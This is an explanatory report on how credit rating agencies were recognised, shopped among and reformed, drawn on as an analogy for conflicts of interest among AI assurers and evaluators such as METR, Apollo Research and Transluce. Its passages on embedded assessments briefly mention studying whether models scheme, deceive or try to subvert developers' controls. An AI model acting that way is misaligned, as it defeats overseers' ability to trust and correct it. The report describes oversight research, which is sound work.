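In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds and chose credit ratings as the measure of risk. It worried that a bogus firm might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, so it counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The worry was reasonable, but the SEC gave this status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch without publishing criteria for obtaining it. It recognised only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. Congress wrote criteria into law in 2006.

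Meanwhile, in the early 1970s, the agencies had begun to charge bond issuers instead of investors. By the middle of the decade, an issuer could choose and pay the agency that rated its bonds, and many of the buyers were legally required to use that rating.

*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) provides good evidence that issuers gain from a rating's legal status, separately from the information it contains. The Canadian agency DBRS already rated a number of companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition gave investors no new information about those companies, but it let regulated investors use DBRS's ratings to meet regulatory requirements. Where DBRS rated a company one notch (one step on the scale) better than the other agencies did, the company's cost of debt then fell by about 0.39 percentage points, and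 the effect was larger near the boundary between investment grade and "junk". DBRS's lower ratings did not raise borrowing costs in the same way, as they should have if recognition had simply improved the agency's standing.

The evidence that recognition caused the concentration is weaker. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, blames regulators for much of it but concedes that reputation and economies of scale would have kept the number of agencies small anyway. Mennillo and Sinclair argue in *A hard nut to crack* that a rating is useful because it is a central judgement to which everyone refers, so the industry could not work with a great many suppliers. On this view, oligopoly is inherent to rating, and a regulator who admits new agencies shouldn't expect many customers to use them. More than 80 agencies operate worldwide, but most keep to one country or speciality.

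### Mortgage securities before 2008

The rules faced their most severe test in structured finance. Investment banks pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the payments into slices called tranches. Lower tranches absorbed losses first, so the top tranche could get an AAA rating even if many of the loans were weak. The top tranche's safety depended on how many borrowers would default at the same time, which the agencies had to estimate with little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices.

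Kruck reports that in 2004 at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to credit ratings. For mortgage securities, the important rules were capital requirements. According to the Mercatus Center, a bank had to hold capital worth 4% of the value of ordinary mortgages but only 1.6% of the value of mortgage-backed securities rated AA or better. With $4 million of capital, it could hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages.

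A bank that wanted to expand had reason to welcome a high grade on the securities it bought, even a grade it doubted. Issuer and buyer both gained from leniency, and the cost fell on depositors, taxpayers and others who had no part in choosing the agency. This undermines the usual defence of client-paid ratings, which is that the people who use them will punish a lenient agency.

The ratings did very badly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. A Senate subcommittee reported the same year that agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

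However, a downgrade is a change of opinion, not a loss. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracks payments on privately issued residential mortgage securities and finds that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% of their value on average by 2013, with smaller losses on those backed by subprime loans. Even 2.3% is far more than an AAA grade is supposed to imply, and the study excludes the more complicated securities that banks built out of lower tranches, where many of the worst losses fell. Still, the results suggest that the agencies overreacted in 2008 and 2009 after underreacting for years. Because the rules tied capital to ratings, each downgrade also raised the capital that regulated holders needed when they could least afford it.

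This does not prove that the rules made the ratings inaccurate. Investors who were not required to use ratings bought the same securities, partly because the agencies had a good record with corporate and government bonds. Mennillo and Sinclair point out that agencies rate many governments without a fee and have made serious errors in those ratings too, such as downgrading Asian countries in 1997 and 1998 by more than their economies justified. The crisis is better evidence for the last of the four premises. Banks, insurers and pension funds all relied on the same mistaken view of mortgages at the same time because rules required them to use the agencies' ratings.

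### Ratings shopping

An issuer can inflate its rating without corrupting anyone. Suppose a bond deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade, and three agencies rate it honestly but imperfectly. Each is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high, and their errors are independent. If the issuer hires one agency and publishes the result, the bond has a one-in-three chance of reaching investment grade.

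Now let the issuer see all three ratings and publish only the highest. The bond misses investment grade only if none of the agencies errs upwards, which has a probability of (2/3)³, or 8/27. It therefore succeeds 19 times in 27, about 70% of the time. All three err downwards once in 27 cases, so the average error in the published rating is

(19 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 27 = 18/27

or two thirds of a notch in the issuer's favour. With five agencies to choose from it is 0.86 of a notch. If each agency's errors were two notches instead of one, the inflation would double as well. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a formal model with the same tendency, in which complex securities produce more disagreement among honest raters and so more for an issuer to gain by shopping.

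An investor who suspects that two worse ratings exist can adjust the published one downward. A bank applying a legal threshold of BBB− has no need to, because the bond qualifies whether or not the bank makes that adjustment. Ratings shopping therefore benefits issuers most where rules require investors to rely on ratings. It stops working if the issuer must publish every rating it obtains and the rule uses the middle one, which in this example is right on average.

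Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found signs of ratings shopping in the structured securities that collapsed. Agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one agency had rated, and downgraded them more severely. Issuers keeping only the most generous rating would produce this pattern, although weaker deals might have had fewer ratings for other reasons.

Issuers of these securities still change agencies easily. The SEC (2025) tracked ratings of deals that pool mortgages on many commercial buildings. DBRS rated nine of 25 deals in 2022, none of 26 in 2023 and one of 13 in the first half of 2024. Fitch rated every deal in all three periods. DBRS may have been stricter than its rivals, or it may have been slower or more expensive.

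Companies have less room to shop for ratings on corporate bonds. Richard Sibthorpe, who works for Morningstar DBRS, as the Canadian agency is now known, calculates in *Finishing What Congress Started* that at the end of 2024 S&P had rated 94.3% of 5,588 investment-grade bonds from American companies, and Moody's 98.6%. He presents these figures as a failure of competition, which they are, but a company that routinely gets both ratings can't hide the lower one. He also praises structured finance because issuers can switch agencies between deals at almost no cost, but the same low cost makes shopping cheap.

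### Whether more agencies improve ratings

The worked example suggests that extra raters make things worse when the client chooses which opinion to publish. Economists have tested the effect of competition in real markets, with mixed results.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the rise of Fitch to study how competition affects ratings. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch became a serious third competitor between the mid-1990s and 2006, but it grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the older agencies' ratings where Fitch was strong and where it was weak. As Fitch's share rose, those ratings moved closer to AAA, became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded, and predicted default less well. Safer companies could explain the higher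 ratings, but not why the ratings carried less information.

But Fitch did not expand at random, and it may have won business in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the link between Fitch's share and the ratings of Moody's and S&P. They attributed the link to unobserved differences between industries, and after allowing for these they found no sign that competition from Fitch had inflated ratings. Their result removes much of the support for a general claim that competition corrupts raters, but it doesn't show that competition improves them, which legislators in Washington and Brussels had hoped it would do.

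Evidence from the market for insurer ratings is more encouraging. For decades, A.M. Best was almost the only agency that rated the financial strength of American insurance companies, until S&P entered in the late 1980s. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartashova and Phillips, 2012) compared the financial condition of insurers that held similar grades from the two agencies and found that S&P required greater strength for a given grade. The insurers that sought a second rating tended to be the better companies within each of Best's grades, because a stricter test let them stand out from weaker companies with the same grade. People who read both ratings therefore learned more about insurers than they could from Best's ratings alone.

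One possible reason for the difference is that brokers and corporate customers mostly consulted ratings of insurers by choice, although some contracts set a minimum grade. A new agency therefore had to offer ratings they found useful. An agency whose grades already satisfy bank and pension rules can win clients without persuading readers that its ratings are useful. This explanation fits the argument about required reliance, but it rests on a comparison of two markets that differ in many other ways.

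### What the reforms changed

In 2010 Congress tried to end all at once the reliance on credit ratings that federal rules had required for seven decades. The Dodd-Frank Act removed ratings from several federal statutes and gave every federal agency a year to find and replace the references in its own rules. At the time, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules and notices, contained about 2,000 mentions of credit ratings.

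Regulators missed the deadline, and by Kruck's count they had properly carried out only a minority of the Act's rating-related requirements by the end of 2016. Compliance was difficult in practice because they still wanted banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, which requires someone to measure the risk. The Federal Reserve didn't have the staff to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions, and nobody seriously considered a government takeover of the rating business. In many cases regulators let large banks use internal ratings instead, so the supervised banks measured the risk of their own assets. Small banks often had no internal rating system.

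Kruck concludes that private firms working on a regulator's behalf become harder to dislodge the more influence they had to begin with, the more authority the regulator gives them, and the longer it depends on them, because officials who can buy answers stop learning how to produce their own. Closer supervision of the rating agencies may also have the awkward side effect of making them look more official and trustworthy.

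State insurance regulators replaced ratings for one type of asset, mortgage securities. From 2009 they hired two investment firms, Pimco and later BlackRock, to estimate losses on the securities that insurers held. Because the regulators chose the firms, insurers couldn't shop for favorable estimates. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, judged the estimates informative but found that insurers' capital requirements fell sharply, because the regulators had at the same time changed the formula that turned risk into required capital. Removing a conflict of interest from an assessment therefore doesn't stop regulators from loosening the rule that uses it.

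The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new structured security. The final Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported to Congress in December 2012 (listed in *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*) but never adopted the scheme. The legal scholar Jeffrey Manns, in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, blames the lack of a good measure of performance. A board that rewards accurate agencies needs a benchmark for accuracy, but agencies will adjust their methods to score well on it and may all come to rate alike. Anyone who assigned assurers to AI developers would face the same problem.

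The European Union adopted rotation, which limits how long an issuer can keep the same agency. The European Commission had proposed it for ratings in general, but the 2013 law applied it only to re-securitisations, which are securities built from other structured securities. Issuers of these must normally change agencies after four years. Few issuers were selling such products after the crisis, so the rule has rarely applied. The EU also requires ratings from two agencies for every structured security.

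A less strict EU rule applies when an issuer plans to hire two or more rating agencies. The issuer must consider an agency with no more than 10% of the market, and must record any decision not to hire one. The *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, lists 19 firms and groups. Sixteen of them qualify, and together they have about 8% of the market. The combined share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch rose from 90.3% to 91.9% in a year.

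The table shows ESMA's figures, based on 2024 revenue, alongside the SEC's count of ratings outstanding in the United States at the end of 2023. The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each market, and every value is well above the American threshold of 1,800.

| Market | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Three together | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all ratings | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | 94.2% | 3,670 |
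| US, without government securities | 32.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 78.6% | 2,300 |
| US, asset-backed securities | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 67.2% | 2,170 |
| EU, revenue | 50.4% | 29.6% | 11.8% | 91.9% | 3,570 |

In 2007 the three agencies had 98.8% of all US ratings, and they have lost fewer than five percentage points in nearly two decades of reform. Newcomers have done best in asset-backed securities, where issuers switch easily, though their share there is slightly inflated because DBRS moved many of its ratings into that category in 2023. Agencies can also publish ratings that issuers haven't ordered and don't have to pay for. In Europe, Scope Ratings, a German agency, has rated a third of the corporate securities that ESMA counts but earns only 1.2% of the revenue.

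Private contracts keep the established agencies in place even where regulators have withdrawn, and Sibthorpe gives several examples. The iBoxx bond indices, which S&P owns, recognise only the three large agencies. Many investment funds may buy a bond only if S&P or Moody's has rated it, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, accepts only the big three in several of its programmes. Funds demand ratings from the agencies that indices recognise, and issuers pay for them. A legislature cannot end this arrangement by deleting references to ratings from statutes, which supports Mennillo and Sinclair's view that the agencies' position never depended on law alone.

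### The dispute over private credit

Dodd-Frank's instructions applied to federal agencies, but states regulate American insurers and still use credit ratings to set their capital requirements. Insurance therefore shows what happens where regulators kept requiring ratings and the number of raters grew.

Insurers have invested heavily in private credit, loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies. Each loan needs a designation from 1, the safest, to 6. An unrated loan counts as a 6, which requires the most capital. An insurer can pay for a designation from the valuation office of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together. It can also use a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. These letters made up 42% of the filings the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% the year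 before, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies such as Egan-Jones, Kroll and Morningstar DBRS write most of them.

In 2024 the NAIC published a study of these letters. In the study, designations based on them averaged 2.74 notches higher than those from the NAIC's own office. The gap was three notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In May 2025 Fitch used the study to criticise Kroll and other rivals. Kroll called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of using it to win business. The NAIC had already withdrawn the study that month for "further editorial work", but Fitch stood by its report and said earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. This account comes from Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), also a competitor of these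 agencies, collected and sent to ESMA.

The study also covered 109 securities that moved from an NAIC designation to a private rating in 2023. The private rating was higher than the designation for 80% of them and lower for 4%. Even honest agencies would produce mostly upgrades, as in the example of the three agencies, because an insurer that already has a good designation has little reason to pay for another opinion, and one that gets a lower rating has little reason to use it. The comparison can't show whether the NAIC's office or the agencies judged the loans better, but it does show that insurers' choices push capital requirements down in either case.

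Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or about 180 per analyst. Kroll (KBRA) gave an AAA rating to the top tranche of a security from the car lender Tricolor a few months before Tricolor went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations of fraud. *Private and Public Ratings*, Kroll's June 2026 defence of its methods, reports that the firm's private ratings were about as stable as its public ones and that it produces both in the same way. But a wrong rating can also be stable, and outsiders can't check most of the private ratings because they can't see them.

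Regulators have begun to respond. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned that ratings of private loans might be "systemically" inflated. ESMA issued a *Call for Evidence on the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*, and Scope's collection was a response to it. The SEC issued an order about Egan-Jones on 12 August 2026, and Egan-Jones (2026) answered the next day with a statement outlining its "path to registration".

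Most of the agencies under suspicion here are small challengers of the kind reformers wanted to encourage. They grew because insurers needed a grade for legal purposes and the largest agencies had mostly stayed out of the business. A market with more suppliers can also fail if clients choose the opinion, the rules give it legal effect, and few people can read it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

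California's planned designation of AI auditors resembles the SEC's recognition of rating agencies, but California must set its criteria in advance, which the SEC failed to do for three decades. Both arrangements risk making regulators dependent on the firms they recognize. Kruck expects regulators to lose control fastest when they need knowledge they lack and have few other places to get it. Regulators of frontier AI start in that position, which financial regulators took decades to reach.

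AI developers could also shop for favorable assessments, as issuers have done with credit ratings. An evaluator's verdict on a new model is at least as uncertain as a rating of a complex security. If a developer can commission several confidential assessments and publish only one, that one is likely to be flattering even if every evaluator is honest. A summary of an Illinois audit must be published, but a developer could first hold informal trial reviews to find out which firm would be most favorable.

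A good AI assurance report has so far brought much smaller rewards than a high credit rating. A rating of AA or better cut a bank's capital requirement for mortgages by 60%, but no AI law yet offers a comparable benefit for a clean audit. The incentives would be more like those in the rating business if insurers gave large discounts for clean audits, or if customers' contracts named particular assurers, as investment mandates name S&P and Moody's.

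AI assurance also lacks the kind of outside evidence that eventually exposed the rating agencies. Before 2008, mortgage securities sometimes offered higher yields than corporate bonds with the same rating, a sign that the ratings might be unreliable. Becker and Milbourn could test ratings against yields and defaults. Assurers of recruitment software or customer-service chatbots may eventually build a similar record, but even a long record would prove little about the rare catastrophes that worry frontier regulators.

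Suppose an agency gives 1,000 bonds a grade that implies a 1% chance of default. About ten should default, so if 40 do in an ordinary year, everyone can see that the grade was wrong. Now suppose an assurer reports that each of ten frontier models has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, when the true chance is 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the assurer had been right, it would have been 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the assurer's estimate over the true one by only about two and a half to one.

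## Conflicts of interest between assurers and the companies they assess

If ten years without a catastrophe provide little evidence of whether an estimate of catastrophic risk was good, a relying party has to judge an assurer partly by its ties to the developer. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an assurer a reason to favour a particular result. An assurer can have one despite good intentions and conduct, so finding a conflict doesn't prove that a report is wrong.

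METR needs Anthropic's permission to see internal material, which gives it a reason to keep the company content. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) responded publicly that the evidence presented did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the staff survey that Anthropic relied on and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that included its own tests. This case can be cited as evidence either for or against METR's independence. To find out whether ties influence assurers, researchers need many reports and an independent measurement to compare them with.

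### Kinds of tie

Fees are the most familiar source of conflict. Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on the result, but even an assurer on a fixed-price contract has a reason to please the client, because the client might pay it more fees in future.

An assurer that also sells advice has a reason to protect its earlier work as well as its income. If it helped design a safeguard, reporting that the safeguard fails means admitting its advice was bad. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and it exists even if the advice was free.

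An evaluator's staff may hold shares in the developer, or the developer may own part of the evaluator. A competitor of the developer may also own part of the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be too harsh. An assurer that raises money from people worried about AI also has some reason to report worrying results, though people who discuss these conflicts usually assume that the danger is leniency.

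Donations matter because many evaluators of frontier models are non-profits. Even a donor who attaches no conditions can decide whether to give again next year. Job offers affect individuals, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may hide this from colleagues who would object.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for future access, even when developers don't pay them. An evaluator can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and without such studies the evaluator has less to publish and less to show its donors. Rules about money don't remove this dependence, which will last as long as developers decide who gets access.

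### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best causal evidence about auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

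The scheme already had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants in the comparison group that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

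The experiment included all 473 plants that were subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
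- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

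Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because a reading far below it would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a reduction of 80%.

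When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most if an auditor reported honestly.

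In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and the same firms' readings were more truthful under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. Firms that misreported for paying clients reported much more accurately for plants that had not chosen them, although psychologists including Max Bazerman had suggested that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it impossible to stay impartial.

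Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a bundle, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from a randomised test. They also give reasons to think that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks would leave room for bribes. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still pick their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would continue to attract business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

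Advocates of taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers can therefore cite Gujarat only as evidence for the whole set of reforms, and the back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement with the same instruments. AI evaluators could similarly rerun a standard test on the same version of a model, if the developer let them in. But much of an AI audit consists of judging whether safety procedures are adequate, and two competent, honest teams may disagree about that.

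### How the number of clients changes the incentive

Concentration can reduce or worsen a conflict of interest, depending on how many clients the assurer has and how much each one pays. For example, two assurers might each spend 90% of their revenue. One has 40 clients that each pay $1 million a year, so it earns $40 million and spends $36 million. The other serves three large AI developers that each pay $10 million a year, so it earns $30 million and spends $27 million.

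If a client leaves after a critical report, the first assurer still has $39 million in revenue and makes a profit without cutting costs. The second has $20 million to cover costs of $27 million and must quickly cut about a quarter of its spending, probably by dismissing staff. Even honest managers at the second assurer could be more nervous when they review the next draft report on a large client.

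A large client base also gives an assurer more to lose from being caught. Suppose each of an assurer's *n* clients is equally profitable, a critical report has a probability *p* of losing the client concerned, and a lenient report has a probability *q* of coming to light and losing all of them. Measured in clients, honesty then has an expected cost of *p* and leniency an expected cost of *q* × *n*. Leniency pays only when

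q < p / n

If half of critical reports lead the client to leave, an assurer with three clients gains from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. For an assurer with 40 clients, the chance must be below 1 in 80, or 1.25%. Back-checks reduce the incentive to be lenient because they raise the chance of exposure.

The argument assumes that an assurer will lose its business if its leniency is exposed, which is less likely when clients have few other assurers to turn to. If a scandal drove away only four of the larger assurer's 40 clients, leniency would be profitable at any chance of exposure below 12.5%, which is not far from the smaller assurer's figure. Exposure is also unlikely when the report concerns a rare catastrophe. A dominant assurer of frontier models could therefore have a few very large clients, little fear of exposure and no serious rival, a worse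 combination than that of either assurer in the example.

There is some evidence that the amount of business at stake affects judgements. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the credit ratings that an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

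### Advice sold beside assessment

The best-known example of this conflict comes from financial audit. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that American auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

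ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits them from selling consultancy on such systems. An accredited certifier therefore can't design a company's AI management system and then certify it under ISO/IEC 42001. But much of the AI assurance on sale isn't accredited certification, so the rule doesn't cover it.

The White House accord has no comparable rule. Desai describes a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, agrees a narrow scope and receives a favourable report. If the firm helped to design those controls, she argues, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start and to undergo independent quality review. Schellman, the firm she heads, sells such services, but she is right about self-review. A large accounting or consulting firm that advises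 all six signatories on AI might struggle to find one it could audit without reviewing its own work.

Compliance software creates a less obvious version of the conflict. A company pays a vendor such as Vanta or Drata to prepare it for an audit, and the vendor can introduce it to audit firms that know the software. The vendor wants its customers to pass quickly, and an auditor that fails too many of them may get fewer introductions. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients that each pay 1% of its fees, and it got 60 of them through one vendor. The firm could comply with a rule based only on what each client pays, even though the vendor influences 60% of its fees. If a few vendors come to dominate the market, more auditors will be in this position.

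Advice to frontier developers is often free. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says the organisation continued to help AI companies develop their frontier safety policies. METR takes no fee from these companies, so it has no consulting income to protect. But if METR became an Illinois auditor, it could have to check whether a developer follows a safety framework that METR had helped to improve.

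Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, has a similar history with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, including whether OpenAI's training encourages them to. The two organisations had earlier studied OpenAI's training methods together, including one meant to prevent "scheming", or covert pursuit of aims the developer doesn't share. Apollo looked for weaknesses, which is much less of a problem than having designed the method, and the experience also qualifies it for the new work. The announcement lists the joint research, so readers can take it into account.

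### Donations and access at the frontier

The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), writes that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they select. This overlooks the government institutes, but developers do select the private evaluators. Unlike most auditors, these evaluators often receive no payment from the developer that selects them.

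METR has the strictest published rule about money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run models without the usual charge. METR still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A new evaluator might find it much harder to turn down the same donors.

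Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the organization received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

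A third of revenue from one company's employees is about the share that each developer had in the three-client example. Losing all of it would hurt just as much, but individual donors are less likely than a single client to leave all at once. They may also be giving because they want someone to scrutinise their employer. But donors who hold shares can afford to give more when their company does well, and a damaging evaluation could reduce what they have to give. The published figures count only people who were employees when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a donor who had left Anthropic with a fortune in its shares.

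Transluce has several safeguards against these risks. It takes no money that would give a donor control over what it publishes, and as an organisation it holds no shares in AI developers. No one who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, may evaluate its systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a model, it also discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or employees of either have given it money. This disclosure rule matters now because Transluce is assessing OpenAI, the main rival of the company whose employees gave Transluce the most money.

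The terms of that assessment show how a developer can influence an assessor it does not pay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing how the company tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the individual staff and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

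Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the terms. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better access from the company it is assessing. The agreement offers some protection, since Transluce keeps editorial control, will say which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Committee members can then see findings that the public can't, but this helps the public only if the committee acts on them.

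Anthropic has had similar powers over METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed their METR review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after showing it the draft. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out under an agreement that gave METR much deeper access and let Anthropic redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes the evaluator's independence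 more important.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Section 2.2 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard from 4 December 2025, requires that the company whose AI is being tested (the "system provider") have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. The standard ends with a checklist that an evaluator can fill in and publish with its findings. Transluce chairs the Forum and METR staff contributed to the standard, so two of the evaluators that use AEF-1 helped to write it.

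*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the rules that medical and scientific journals have developed over decades of dealing with industry money. The conflict policy of the leading group of medical editors is about a page long. AEF-1 is much longer but, in Bak-Coleman's view, misses conflicts that the shorter policy would catch, and it makes no use of the large literature on conflicts of interest.

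The most convincing criticism is that the employment question in Section 2.4(5) covers only current work. The question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the system provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the provider last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

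Bak-Coleman found three cases that the checklist question about simultaneous employment does not cover. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published shortly before the company's stock-market debut, an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was "No", which was correct. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o safety document later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

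The job-talks case is less damaging to METR than it first appears, because Bak-Coleman's source for it is the disclosures section of METR's own report. No question in the checklist required METR to disclose the talks. Disclosure warns readers about the tie, but they still can't tell whether the evaluator judged the evidence more kindly, especially when Anthropic has redacted so much of it. California's coming ban on job negotiations during an audit would probably not cover a voluntary assessment like METR's.

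Another gap is that section 2.2 rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by that company's competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaching this section. If the competitor held shares in the evaluator, section 2.4(3) would require only disclosure. American heart associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

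Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is an example of a possible conflict. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names it as one of four organisations that will work inside OpenAI, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, its main competitor, and OpenAI might reasonably worry about where its secrets will go. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI still chose the company, and its protocols for the four assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

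The AI Evaluator Forum took a stricter position on this point in its later open letter on independence, published in September 2026. It asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an organisation embedded in any such company, or have other significant business with it. Under that wording, a competitor of the assessed company could not control the evaluator, though it is unclear whether a small investment counts as ownership.

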